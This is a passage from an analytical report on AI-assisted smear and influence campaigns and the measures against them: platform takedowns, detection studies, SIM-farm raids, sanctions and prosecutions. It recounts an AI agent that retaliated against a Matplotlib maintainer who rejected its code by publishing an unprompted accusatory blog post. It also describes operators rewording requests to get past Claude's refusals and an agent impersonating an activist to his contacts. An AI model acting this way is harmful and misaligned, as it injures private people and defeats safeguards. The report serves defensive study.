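| Accounts | 35 | Not given for Iran |
| Use of AI | Some of the content | Agents created and ran the accounts |

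The Iranian campaigns described by the Times and Meta are almost certainly the same, since the Times reported 80,000 followers and Meta reported 79,400. The "hundreds" of agents in the Times refers to the campaigns of all the countries and companies together, so Iran's share could have been small. Some Iranian accounts may also have been on X or TikTok, where Meta can't count them, but the two follower counts are so close that any such accounts must have had few followers or been left out of the Times's total.

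The disagreement about agents is harder to settle. Meta mentions AI only as a source of memes and other content, and describes operators who managed the accounts. A platform can see what an account does and where it connects from, but may not be able to tell what software is running it. Intelligence officials may know more, but they spoke anonymously and the public can't examine their evidence. *The New York Times* may be right that agents ran 35 accounts, but that would be a much smaller operation than "hundreds of agents" suggests, and a couple of people could manage that many accounts by hand.

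The operators' accounts attracted tens of thousands of followers with memes. The operators also messaged prominent politicians and news outlets proposing to make content together, but a Meta spokesperson told Axios that none of those attempts succeeded (*Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*, 2026). The spokesperson described the engagement as "meaningful but limited".

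### Named targets without a known client

Most cases in which an AI system clearly helped to attack particular people had no commercial client. In the most elaborate, described in Anthropic's September report, one person used Claude under a persona called "Deadshot". A standing instruction file set the same mission in hundreds of sessions, to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. Anthropic linked the work with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates.

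The operator ran about 300 inauthentic influencer accounts, impersonated a real Swiss organisation to publish human-rights reports, and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the United Nations Human Rights Council. The same person compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on journalists, and dossiers on UN experts who had criticised Emirati conduct in Sudan. Anthropic rated the operation Category Three and couldn't confirm that the dossiers had reached anybody.

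This is very like the job that the same state paid Alp Services millions of euros to do, except that the newer operation had one person at its centre. The comparison is loose because the amplifying accounts also cost money, and nobody has shown that the new dossiers did the harm that Nada attributes to the old ones. On the market view, clients with their own staff will stop needing some firms, and this is the first case that seems to fit. It would fit less well if the operator turned out to be a contractor, because the UAE would then only have found a much smaller supplier.

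Another operation in the report used an agent more fully. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, and found that at least four of its operators worked for media outlets of the group's political front. They shared a Claude-based agent that kept long-term memory files and could keep producing content without a person directing each session. They had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts never realised they were talking to an agent.

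That is the best field evidence on whether an agent can keep up a false identity with people who answer back, which the experiments did not test. But the contacts already trusted the man, and a persona posing as the builder's former employee could not count on that. A committee also approved the output of the campaign, which Anthropic put in Category Two, so the campaign saved less labour than the agent's independence suggests.

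Two smaller cases in the report each offer evidence of paid work or of agent use, but not both. A Kenyan marketer had Claude write batches of exactly 50 tweets, some of them against the politicians Rigathi Gachagua and Uhuru Kenyatta, and used the same template to promote shops. That looks like paid work, but a person chose every theme, and the tweets stayed in Category One. In Bangladesh, one man's script produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories against opponents of the Awami League, the former ruling party, and queued videos for YouTube weeks ahead. The operation ran with little supervision and reached Category Three, but Anthropic found no proof that the party had paid for it.

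OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* describes how the company banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had tried to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, after she criticised China's human rights record. The user asked a chatbot for a plan, so no agent was involved.

AI-written news sites such as The Wire by Acutus are harder to grade. Knowing that software wrote the articles doesn't tell us who funds a site, whether the software did anything besides writing, or whether an unflattering story was an attack or just poor journalism. Such sites matter here mainly because they make it normal for an article to have no human author, which makes a planted article harder to notice.

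### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

The clearest example of an agent attacking a private individual seems to have involved no client. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used Python charting library Matplotlib, turned down a code contribution from an AI agent because the project wanted a person to be responsible for each change. The agent then went through his past contributions and published a blog post that accused him of hypocrisy and prejudice and speculated that he felt threatened by the agent. Shambaugh described the episode on his own blog, and an anonymous person who claimed to run the agent later said they had not told it to write the post.

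The agent did several of the freelancer's jobs in a row without anyone asking. It chose a target and an angle, researched him, wrote the allegation and published it under its own name. It also had a real grievance with a documented history, which agents usually lack, and this made the post more specific than an invented one. If an agent will do this unprompted, a paying client could presumably get one to do it on request, unless the model refused.

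The post became famous because Shambaugh wrote about it and the press covered it. On a literal reading of the Breakout Scale, that coverage puts one agent's blog post in Category Four, above every commercial campaign described here. An unknown person with no readers could not have drawn that attention, and the post would have stayed in the search results for their name.

### The cases compared

| Case | Paid? | Agent ran several steps? | Named person attacked? | Size | Breakout category |
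|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOIC, 2024 | Reported; ministry denies it | No | No, lawmakers lobbied | 510 Facebook and 32 Instagram accounts | Two at most |
| Bot service, 2025 | Yes | Partly | None known | Over 100 accounts | None given |
| LKM Company | Probably | No, fixed pipeline | None known | About 70 sites, 8,913 articles | Two |
| BBS Bilisim | On sale; no buyer known | Partly, to build the software | Yes, in dossiers | About 1,000 accounts | Two |
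| IntelEye | No client known | Yes | Posts for and against Netanyahu | About 1,000 working accounts | None given |
| Meta's Israeli network | Probably | Partly, automated comments | Election candidates criticised | 1,259 accounts, 4 Pages | None given |
| Iranian network | State-backed | Reported by officials | No single target | 35 accounts | None given |
| "Deadshot" | State-directed | Partly | Yes | About 300 accounts | Three |
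| Shambaugh | No client known | Yes | Yes | One blog post | Four, if the scale applies |

The categories are less firm than they look, because a rating can depend on how much weight an analyst gives to signs of partnership, such as a logo. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) revisits Stop News, a Russian operation that OpenAI had put in Category Three a year earlier, largely because it appeared to have partnerships with other organisations. By August 2025, the X account of its African news brand had 172 followers, and none of its posts seemed to have had more than four retweets.

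All the pieces of a paid smear campaign run by agents therefore exist separately. Companies sell covert influence and use AI to do it. At least one company says it has run agents on live accounts, and at least one commercial operator has prepared false allegations about a named politician. It would be surprising if nobody had yet combined these for a customer, but there is no documented case of it.

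Anthropic's report also covers suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals company data and demands money not to publish it. In one intrusion, agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. So criminals who work for money already use agents for long chains of tasks, though people still choose the victims and collect the payments. Anthropic concludes that the lower cost "makes previously marginal targets viable", which is what the labour view predicts for smears. The comparison is imperfect because a smear's value depends on people believing it, while a stolen database is worth money regardless.

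### Signs that operators are not rushing

The number of fake accounts and posts on X has not jumped, as it should have if agents had already transformed covert influence. Two Six Technologies, which tracks Russian and Chinese accounts there, found that their posts fell by half between 2024 and 2026. Each country kept between 5,000 and 11,000 inauthentic accounts active throughout, and the accounts' original posts did not get longer. The company thinks that operators are probably using AI to improve quality, and that they have not widely adopted agents to create accounts.

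This is good evidence against a flood, at least from the two states with some of the largest programmes. It doesn't contradict the Times, which reported a handful of crude campaigns. One Chinese campaign used agents, but most Chinese operators may still not use them. With roughly the same number of accounts and half the posts, each account posted about half as often, which suggests that operators use cheaper labour to make accounts look more like real people rather than to post more.

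Two Six Technologies can count only the accounts it recognises as inauthentic, so its totals would also fall if accounts became harder to recognise. The finding may not apply to freelancers, who have more reason to try new tools quickly than state programmes with salaried staff and annual plans. A campaign against the builder needs forty accounts, too few to notice in a count of thousands.

### What takedown reports miss

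Nearly all the cases above come from companies that found someone misusing their own product. Anthropic can watch an operation while the operator is still planning it, but admits that it can't follow the content once it goes live. Meta sees the accounts and posts, but usually has to guess at the software behind them. Neither would have seen IntelEye's instructions to its agents, because DeepSeek's model can run on the user's own machines.

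OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a later report in its series, notes that operators may also use different models for different parts of the job, as one Chinese influence operator did. An AI company whose model writes only the polite emails may not know that another model wrote the accusation. This makes agent use look rarer than it is, and operators who run open-weight models make it look rarer still.

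Careless operators are overrepresented in the record, as they are among the exposed firms. LKM ran 70 supposedly independent newsrooms from one set-up. The Bangladeshi operator called his script "fake_news_3.py", and Iranian officials hid their location but named their institutions in conversation with Claude. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 of every 100 operations are careless, and that investigators catch half of those but only one in 20 of the careful ones. They would expose 40 careless operations and one careful one, so careful operations would be a fifth of the trade but about 2% of the record. Any large difference in the chance of detection has this effect.

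The same bias makes campaigns look less effective. An operation that Anthropic stops before it can find an audience is counted as one that failed to find any. Successful smears on private people are also hidden because the target may know only that a bank closed an account. The absence of successful agent-run smears from the record is therefore weak evidence that few exist, though none of this shows that there are many.

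Some of the bias is in the opposite direction. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found and warns that they are not typical misuse, so they probably overstate how inventive the average operator is. Journalists also prefer "first-of-their-kind" campaigns to another troll farm that uses a chatbot. The sample is also very small. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported just over 40 networks in about 20 months, including scams and hacking as well as influence operations.

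The evidence is also slightly out of date. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, the operators in Anthropic's report used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the stronger Fable or Mythos ones. The crude parts of their work in the first half of 2026 may have been due to limits of the models, the safeguards or the operators' patience, and only the operators' patience would be slow to change.

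Small jobs are the hardest to detect. The signs that exposed LKM, thousands of articles in one format and matching stories minutes apart, came from its scale. A freelancer who asks an AI for one critical article about a building firm and a few dozen comments looks much like a local reporter, a dissatisfied customer or a student with an assignment. An AI company that banned everyone who made such a request would mostly ban innocent people.

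## Detection by AI companies and social platforms

Cheaper smear campaigns are a much bigger problem for defenders if they lead to many more campaigns. A team that can expose twenty campaigns a year could expose most of them if there were twenty-five, but only 2% if there were a thousand. A countermeasure scales if its cost to defenders grows more slowly than the number of campaigns it stops.

If a platform's investigators need three weeks to trace one network, tracing ten times as many networks in the same time would take ten times as many investigators. A filter against suspicious sign-ups, by contrast, might cost $2 million to build and one cent for each attempt it blocks. At forty accounts per campaign, a thousand campaigns would add $400 to the cost, and ten thousand would add $4,000. These figures are invented, but real measures fall somewhere between the two examples.

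A measure's effect also depends on which of the operator's costs it raises. Raising the price of a $2 item won't stop anyone. Deleting one freelancer's forty accounts affects only that freelancer, while closing down a supplier can affect everyone who buys from it. Every measure also catches some honest people by mistake, and how many depends mostly on how many of them use the service. A filter that wrongly blocks one honest account in a thousand does about as much harm to honest users in a year with ten smear campaigns as in a year with ten thousand.

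### What an AI company can see

An operator's AI provider may see a campaign weeks before any social platform does, while the operator is still choosing targets and creating fake journalists. Anthropic found operators using Claude to build target databases, write employment contracts and draw up rules for scoring staff. Some reused files of standing instructions almost word for word across hundreds of sessions.

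If a seller runs every client's job from one such file, a company that learns to recognise it can catch the other jobs too, even from a new account. Anthropic says it builds automated detections from the behaviour it finds in each investigation, so the work on one case can stop later ones with little extra work. This is less effective against a freelancer's one-off job, which leaves nothing as distinctive to detect.

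Some investigations start with a tip from outside. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, alerted Anthropic to a Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, Central African Republic, who was using Claude to produce daily material for a radio station that Wagner had set up. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four on the Breakout Scale, higher than either of the commercial operations in the same report. Tips don't scale because they depend on slow work by skilled people, but they can expose campaigns that detection software has missed.

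### Refusals, bans and open-weight models

Refusals cost the company almost nothing because the model makes them without any staff, so on cost alone they scale better than any other measure. They are much less effective at stopping operators. The operator in Bangui asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The seller of the Malaysian platform also settled for milder wording and carried on. In both cases the refusal delayed the operator and kept out the harshest version of the text, but didn't end the campaign.

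Safeguards are also uneven. EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels non-profit that tracks disinformation, summarised a large multilingual study in which models were more likely to produce persuasive disinformation when the request was tailored to a country, an age group or a political leaning. Stricter refusals would also block some honest complaints. If the builder really had cheated a supplier, a model that refused every accusation against a named person would not help the supplier write one.

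Banning an account sets the operator back more than refusing a request, because the operator loses whatever is stored there and has to start again. But operators open new accounts, disguise their location and reach the model through third parties. Some of these third parties also cheat their customers. Anthropic found one group selling discounted access to Claude that secretly passed customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. The risk of such theft may deter a few operators.

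The larger limit is that operators can stop using the big companies' models. IntelEye ran its agents on an open-weight model, and Musser estimates that switching to one costs almost nothing if it is nearly as good. Meta gives away filters that developers can put around a model to block harmful output, but an operator who runs a model privately has no reason to install them. Refusals and bans therefore work only on operators who stay with the big companies' models. Anthropic's nine cases show that some still do, though it is hard to say how long they will.

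### Sharing what one company finds

An investigation does more good if other companies can use the indicators it finds, meaning details that identify the operation, such as a web address or an account name. In the LKM case, one identifier in the hosting set-up tied all the invented newsrooms to a single account. Anthropic published that identifier and a sample of the sites so that other companies could look for the same operator. Anyone can reuse an indicator at almost no cost, so publishing one can help many companies.

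The best figures on signal sharing between companies come from fraud. Meta exchanges signals with more than 95 partners, including companies in other industries, and says this has led directly to the removal of hundreds of thousands of accounts, scam links and other items. In one case, a partner's list of advertising accounts led Meta to a network of more than 10,000 accounts and other assets that targeted older Americans. Sharing signals would probably catch less in smear campaigns, because the accounts and article used against a builder may never appear again, whereas a scam link is the same for every victim.

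Sharing findings also fails if the platform that receives them does not act. According to DiResta, X had largely withdrawn from the industry's system for tracking influence networks by early 2024. The Stanford Internet Observatory then found that accounts Meta had already identified, including 81 linked to China, were still active on X.

### Looking for coordination instead of wording

Platforms can't rely on spotting text that sounds artificial, because people and many detection tools are bad at it. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) reviews studies in which people's precision at spotting sophisticated bots was typically below 0.5, meaning that more than half of the accounts they called bots were not bots. Detection tools often disagreed about the same accounts. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026)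 reports that language models have made simple clues, such as follower counts and posting rates, unreliable.

Coordination detection, which looks for accounts that behave too much alike, works well on older campaigns. *Adaptive Causal Coordination Detection for Social Media* (2026) reports an F1 score of 87.3% on datasets that include the Internet Research Agency's tweets. F1 combines the share of flagged accounts that belong to a campaign with the share of campaign accounts that the detector flags. The agency's tweets came from office workers with targets to meet, so results on them may not carry over to campaigns run by AI agents.

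In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested detectors on campaigns written by a language model. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels about the wars in Gaza and Iran, then inserted groups of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. Each invented channel published ordinary posts as cover while pushing the campaign's story, which concerned fictional organisations or vague rumours. The researchers therefore knew exactly which channels belonged to the campaign, which nobody can know on a real platform.

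Each detector's score is the chance that it ranked a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. One traditional detector looked for identical text, another for shared links and a third for simultaneous posting. Each worked very well on campaigns that showed the pattern it looked for and was useless against the others.

A fourth detector compared the meaning of posts, even across languages. It scored 1.00 on every campaign that pushed its story often, including those with only five channels and those that mixed English and Russian. It wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of ordinary channels.

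The same detector struggled with quiet campaigns. It still scored 0.94 or 0.87, depending on how the model had written the posts, but an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel. To catch 80% of the channels in the harder campaign, the detector had to flag 16.6% of the ordinary ones. With ten campaign channels and 195 ordinary ones, that means wrongly flagging about 32 channels to catch eight.

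On a real platform the ratio would be far worse, because campaign accounts are rarer. If one account in a thousand belonged to a campaign, the same settings applied to a million accounts would catch 800 of the 1,000 campaign accounts and flag about 166,000 innocent ones. Even the 0.3% error rate would mean flagging about 3,000 innocent accounts.

The error rate also varied by political group. The detector wrongly flagged 30% of the channels devoted to alternative views of geopolitics, 27% of those aligned with Iran, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. A simpler detector, which compared words instead of meaning, showed nearly the opposite pattern during the war with Iran, flagging 62.5% of Israeli channels and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. There were only eight Israeli channels, so the percentages for them are rough. Channels that relay the same news agencies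 look coordinated to software, and the political side that does this most can change from month to month.

### Detecting accounts run by agents

TeleTwin's campaigns used a model to write posts but followed a fixed plan for posting them. Agents that choose their own actions might be easier to catch. In a simulation by Orlando and colleagues, agents produced the dense, synchronised reposting that detectors look for, even though nobody had told them to behave like a troll farm.

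*Agents in the Wild* (2026) checked 27,270 agents on Moltbook, a live site where only bots post, for signs that one person was secretly running several of them. These signs included identical posts, near-identical posting times, numbered versions of one name and agents that replied to themselves. The paper found at least one sign in 3,734 agents, or 13.7%. Most of the people running these agents probably weren't trying to hide, so the figure shows that carelessly run agents leave traces, but not how many careful operators a platform would catch.

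Detection could also get harder as honest people use AI more. Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran some of their campaigns inside a simulated Telegram where language models also wrote the ordinary channels. Every detector failed, and the best one scored about 0.6 on a campaign like those it had caught perfectly among real channels. The simulated ordinary channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as real ones did. Real people who use AI for their posts will presumably stay more varied than a hundred copies of one model, so this test is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

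In the simulation, the detector also flagged several ordinary channels as members of the campaign after they saw its story and repeated it in their own words. In the builder's town, a neighbour who believed the rumour and passed it on could be mistaken for a member too.

Smears have to name somebody, which should help detectors. Telegram campaigns about a named organisation were easier to match than vague rumours, but the researchers did not test quiet campaigns that used a name. A shared name also doesn't prove that complaints are a smear, since forty real customers of a bad builder would all name the builder too. If the operator uses two or three personas and emails the council directly, the platform has almost nothing to compare.

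Meta is more confident, writing in August that behavioural detection remained effective against operations that use AI. It said it had found all the networks in its report through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts. But the report can't include networks Meta failed to detect, and the company says defenders' advantage is "real, but likely not indefinite".

### Accounts and phone numbers

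Platforms can detect some fake accounts before an operator puts them to use. Meta disabled more than 575,000 Facebook accounts, most of them created in Pakistan, that had done almost nothing. It thinks somebody was storing them until they looked old enough to be useful in scams. Meta identified them partly from signs at registration, especially their Hindi names, which a script had apparently generated. Some of the names were unpronounceable strings of repeated consonants.

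This kind of check scales. Once Meta knew what to look for, software could search for the rest, and Meta removed the accounts before anyone used them. The same accounts could have been sold to scammers, spammers or smear operators. Honest users with unusual names are most at risk of being wrongly flagged. Sellers can also fix this pattern easily, because a current language model can write a plausible Hindi name.

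Phone numbers are harder to invent. SIM farms receive platforms' sign-up codes in bulk, using devices called SIM boxes, which hold many SIM cards each. In October 2025 police in Latvia and three other countries, working with Europol, broke up one such business in an operation called SIMCARTEL. They seized about 1,200 SIM boxes with 40,000 active cards, arrested seven people and linked the network to more than 49 million accounts, according to TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart*. CyberScoop reported that the service had offered numbers to people in more than 80 countries, and quoted Europol as saying that it let criminals set up fake social media accounts.

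Dividing the accounts by the cards gives about 1,200 accounts per card. The business had probably used many other cards, so the true figure may be lower, but a single raid clearly hit a supplier behind a very large number of accounts. Most of the known harm was fraud. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) reports more than 3,000 victims. Nobody has published evidence that a smear operator was a customer. Raids also have almost no effect on honest users, because few people need phone numbers in bulk.

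But the supply of anonymous accounts comes back after a raid. In late September 2026, Latvian police searched addresses in Riga and seized another 150 SIM boxes with about 4,450 active cards, according to Daily Baltic's *Latvian police seize 150 devices in SIM-card scheme probe* (2026). The suspected business again let customers open anonymous accounts. It had about a ninth as many cards as the first, so smaller sellers may have been filling a gap left by the first raid.

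Phone companies can help find SIM farms, since hundreds of SIM cards working from one room look unusual on a network. Security staff at the operator Tele2 worked with police on the second Riga case. *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026) describes a British trial in which VodafoneThree and the National Crime Agency shared intelligence to locate the farms. If phone companies can do this routinely, the cost of finding each farm should fall.

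Campaign operators also need internet connections that make them look local. Eurojust's *Servers used for cybercrime around the world taken down* (2026) describes action in March against a website that sold access to other people's connections in 102 countries. The site's operators had allegedly obtained that access by infecting victims with malware. One such service, like a SIM farm, can supply many campaigns.

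None of this adds much to the cost of a small smear campaign. In the cheap version of the builder's campaign, forty accounts cost $8. If raids doubled the price of accounts, the cost of that campaign with agents would rise from $150 to $158. The cost of the expensive version would rise from $3,300 to about $3,960, or 20%. Raids on suppliers scale well, but higher account prices matter mostly to operators who need good accounts or thousands of them.

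Requiring identity documents for every SIM card would raise the price more, as it seems to have done in Japan and Australia, but honest users would pay more too. An employee who wants to expose a dangerous employer, or someone hiding from a violent partner, may need an account that can't be traced to them. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has called for an end to widespread online anonymity, though by early March EU DisinfoLab had seen no concrete measures.

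### Removing whole networks

When Meta exposes a covert network, it tries to remove everything at once so that the operators can't continue from any remaining accounts. It has done this to hundreds of networks from 81 countries since 2017. Each new network needs its own investigation, so the approach doesn't seem to scale.

Detection works better against operators who return. Meta has tracked Doppelganger, a Russian campaign, since 2022 and now blocks most of its advertisements automatically, typically before anyone sees them. Knowing who was behind the campaign also helped Meta find an offshoot with only 10 Facebook accounts, 7 Pages and 4 Instagram accounts, about the size of a private smear. Platforms could likewise learn to recognize a firm that sells many smears, but probably not a freelancer who does one job for one client.

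Removal doesn't make operators give up. Doppelganger's activity on Meta's services stopped suddenly in late January 2026, for reasons Meta does not give, and returned in March with attacks on the Hungarian opposition before that country's election. Meanwhile, the same people started several smaller campaigns with different methods. Meta concludes that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". Displacement might be enough for a council that decides in a month, because an operator who loses forty accounts in the third week may not have time to build new ones. This depends on the platform noticing the accounts by then.

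### Why labels don't help with a written accusation

AI companies and platforms can mark machine-made material with a visible label or with hidden data recording how it was made. These provenance marks are useful for pictures and video. The German broadcaster ZDF removed its New York correspondent after finding that she had used an AI-generated video in a report, and a reliable mark might have shown her that the video was AI-generated. A fact-checking review summarised by EU DisinfoLab found AI-made or AI-altered material in 32% of 1,357 claims, so about two-thirds of the claims did not use AI.

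Labelling is much harder for a written accusation, because hidden information in a file disappears when somebody copies the words into an email or a web form. Anthropic found operators asking for text without the usual signs of automation and removing metadata before delivery. A statistical test might still detect the style of a known model. Antonakaki and Ioannidis separated their simulated posts from real ones with a score of 0.96, but they had plenty of examples from the one model they were testing.

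Even a perfectly accurate AI label would show only how someone produced the text. The claim that the builder cheats her subcontractors is just as false if a person wrote it, and an honest supplier may well use AI to write a true complaint. The label will become less informative as more people use AI for everyday writing. The council needs to know who paid for the article, which no label on the text can show.

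| Measure | What it makes dearer | Shared by many campaigns? | Who pays for mistakes | Does it scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Labour, slightly | Yes, on that company's models | People with true complaints | Yes, but weak |
| Bans by AI companies | Model access | Sometimes, if a seller reuses one set-up | Customers whose requests look suspicious | Partly |
| Shared indicators | Risk of getting caught | Only for repeat operators | People wrongly on the list | Yes |
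| Coordination detection | Accounts and labour | Yes | Groups that post alike | For loud campaigns |
| Sign-up checks | Accounts | Yes | People with unusual details | Yes |
| Raids on SIM farms | Accounts | Yes | Almost nobody | Yes, until sellers return |
| Network removal | Accounts and labour | Only for repeat operators | Real people linked to the network | Partly |
| AI labels on text | Almost nothing | Yes | Honest users of AI | Yes, but very weak |

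### The price of automated enforcement

Measures that scale do so mostly by removing people from the decision, so their errors reach users before anyone has checked them. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) collects several cases of such errors affecting political accounts in autumn 2026, all involving Meta and all from the last weeks before elections in Brazil and the United States.

In Brazil, Meta employees acknowledged in internal messages that restrictions had hindered President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's accounts during the campaign, according to a Reuters report that the newsletter cites. Meta denies favouring either side. In the United States, automated systems stopped the organisers of the "No Kings: Vote Early" demonstrations from reaching their followers. Meta also suspended an Instagram page that Angie Nixon, a Senate candidate in Florida, used to reach Latino voters, during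 a get-out-the-vote rally.

The newsletter clearly blames automated systems only in the "No Kings" case, and nobody has shown that software for catching fake networks was at fault in any of the cases. Such software could plausibly mistake a real protest for a fake network, because organisers of a national protest ask thousands of people to post the same message and link on the same day, which is close to what the software looks for. EU DisinfoLab argues that companies use the phrase "technical incidents" to avoid responsibility for how they design their products, though it is not neutral, since it campaigns for stricter enforcement against platforms. Whatever the cause, a candidate who loses a page in the last week of a campaign can't make up the lost time.

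These mistakes became public because the victims were famous or had press officers. If the same software suspended the builder's business page while the council was considering her bid, no newspaper would report it. She would lose the easiest way to answer the rumour, and customers might take the missing page as confirmation. A platform that tightened its filters to protect people like her would have to weigh such mistakes against the benefit, and outsiders can't check whether it does.

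### Who can check the results

Outsiders now learn about removals less often than they did. Meta published reports on coordinated inauthentic behaviour almost every month in 2021 and quarterly from mid-2022 to late 2024 (Meta, 2024). It now publishes them twice a year. The August 2026 report mostly covers the first half of the year, so a network that Meta removed in January might not become public for seven months. By then, a bank or a council will usually have made its decision.

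Outside researchers used to fill part of the gap. DiResta, who did this work at the Stanford observatory, explains that a platform can see technical traces such as login patterns, while outsiders can follow an operation across several sites. Their findings didn't always support the platform's account of who was behind a network. The process could be quick. Twitter released its data on the six networks aimed at the 2022 midterms on 26 October, the day before Elon Musk bought the company. The Stanford team and the Digital Forensic Research Lab published their analysis on 1 November. Within months, the political attacks that later closed the observatory had made such cooperation toxic. The American government also dismantled its own centre for countering foreign propaganda.

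Some of the old system is coming back. In August, X announced a takedown of suspected Chinese accounts, its first public takedown in years. Shortly afterwards, a State Department contractor advertised for researchers who could map bot networks and work with universities. DiResta has an obvious interest in showing that the old system was worth keeping, but the advertisement suggests that some officials now want part of it back.

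Researchers in Europe are using the courts to get data from platforms. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on large online platforms, gives researchers a right to some platform data. In early 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit based in the city, access to data for a study of the Hungarian elections. EU DisinfoLab interprets the ruling as confirming that civil-society groups can enforce this right in national courts without waiting for the European Commission to act. X is challenging a €120 million fine from the Commission under the same law. The United States has imposed travel bans on some of the Europeans involved in enforcing the law, including a co-founder of HateAid, a German group.

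The right to data covers research into risks to society as a whole, and the Berlin case concerned a national election. Nobody has counted how often groups of accounts join in attacking private individuals, and a researcher could probably use this right to measure it. The builder couldn't use it to find out who was behind the forty accounts attacking her.

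## Action against sellers and clients, and remedies for targets

A platform can remove forty fake accounts, but it can't punish the rival bidder who paid for them or clear the builder's name. Governments, courts and professional bodies sometimes can, but they handle one case at a time, so most of their measures do badly on the scaling test unless one punishment deters many other sellers and clients.

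### Sanctions and trade blacklists

American sanctions freeze the US assets of a person or company and forbid Americans to deal with them. Suppliers need a licence to provide American technology, including software, to firms on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Neither the sanctions list nor the Entity List seems to include a firm known mainly for smearing private people, so the evidence on these measures comes from related trades.

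The closest case is Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign. The European Union sanctioned two Moscow companies behind it, Social Design Agency and Structura, in July 2023, and the US Treasury followed in March 2024. Doppelganger was still active two years later. The companies worked for the Russian state, which can pay them through Russian banks, so the sanctions probably did them little harm.

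Governments can also lift sanctions early. Intellexa is a group of companies that makes Predator, software for hacking phones. *Intellexa's Predator spyware used to hack iPhone of journalist in Angola* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reports Amnesty International's finding that a government customer used Predator in 2024 against Teixeira Cândido, an Angolan journalist. The United States sanctioned people and companies in the group in March and September 2024. On 30 December 2025, the Treasury lifted sanctions on three of the seven sanctioned individuals. According to a letter from five senators, published by Senator Bennet's office (2026), one was a top executive and another was the true owner of the company with the rights to distribute Predator. The senators complained that Congress had received no explanation. An American official told Reuters that the three had asked for a review and shown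 they were separating themselves from Intellexa. Earlier that month, Google's security researchers had warned that Intellexa was evading the restrictions and still selling.

The latest attempt to act against sellers concerns hackers for hire, who can supply stolen emails for a smear. On 9 September 2026, two senators and a congressman asked the Commerce Department to put three Indian firms on the Entity List. In their letter, released by Senator Wyden's office (2026), they accuse the firms of more than 15 years of espionage against Americans, including over 1,000 lawyers. Two of the firms are BellTroX and CyberRoot. The third, Appin Technology, has renamed itself Sunkissed Organic Farms, and such name changes could easily make blacklisted firms hard to track.

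The request came late, as researchers had already linked BellTroX to a large hacking operation in 2020 (Citizen Lab, *Group of Bipartisan Lawmakers Ask US Government to Ban Several Hack-for-Hire Firms*, 2026). It also may not succeed. A July letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cited reports that the bureau in charge of the list had failed to update it meaningfully.

Even a lasting blacklisting applies to a company, and its staff can still use their skills elsewhere. The spyware maker NSO Group has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List since November 2021. Lee (2026), a member of Congress, pointed out to the department that NSO has new owners and managers and is trying to mend its reputation. Some former NSO employees founded IntelEye.

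### Expulsion from a profession

Bell Pottinger, a London public relations firm, collapsed faster than any sanctioned company. From early 2016 it worked for Oakbay, a company owned by South Africa's Gupta family, reportedly for £100,000 a month. The firm's campaign blamed the country's inequality on "white monopoly capital", and fake Twitter accounts spread the message. Johann Rupert, a billionaire and former client, accused Bell Pottinger of turning on him.

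South Africa's main opposition party complained about the PR firm Bell Pottinger to the Public Relations and Communications Association, the British trade body, in July 2017. The association expelled the firm on 4 September for at least five years. Eight days later Bell Pottinger went into administration, a form of insolvency.

The process took about two months and cost the party very little. The association could only take away Bell Pottinger's membership. The damage came from losing clients such as HSBC, which didn't want to be associated with the firm. The threat of expulsion works on a seller with a brand and respectable clients, but an apparently unregistered firm like BlackCore or a freelancer on a criminal forum has no membership to lose.

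### Criminal prosecution in China

China prosecutes the sellers. In September 2013 its highest court and its top prosecutors ruled that publishing information online for payment, while knowing it is false, can count as the crime of illegal business operations. An individual becomes liable at a turnover of 50,000 yuan, about $7,000, or a profit of 20,000 yuan. The thresholds for companies are 150,000 and 50,000 yuan. In November 2014 a Beijing court sentenced Yang Xiuyu, founder of the online marketing firm Erma, to four years in prison for this offence.

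Firms are more likely than freelancers to reach these limits. At $330 a job, roughly what the cheap campaign against the builder cost without agents, a freelancer would reach the turnover limit on the 22nd job, or the profit limit on about the ninth if nearly all the money were profit. Someone who did a single job for a rival bidder would not commit this offence, but might still be charged with criminal defamation.

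Chinese police have pursued clients too. In October 2010 they detained a manager at the dairy company Mengniu and staff of a public relations agency over an online campaign against children's milk made by its competitor Yili. Mengniu apologised but denied ordering the campaign, saying the manager had acted alone.

The Chinese AI cases best known abroad don't involve hired attacks. In 2024 police announced that a man had run 842 accounts through five companies and used AI to produce up to 7,000 articles a day. One article falsely reported an explosion in Xi'an. The man earned his money from readers' clicks. Police gave him a short administrative detention, which requires no trial.

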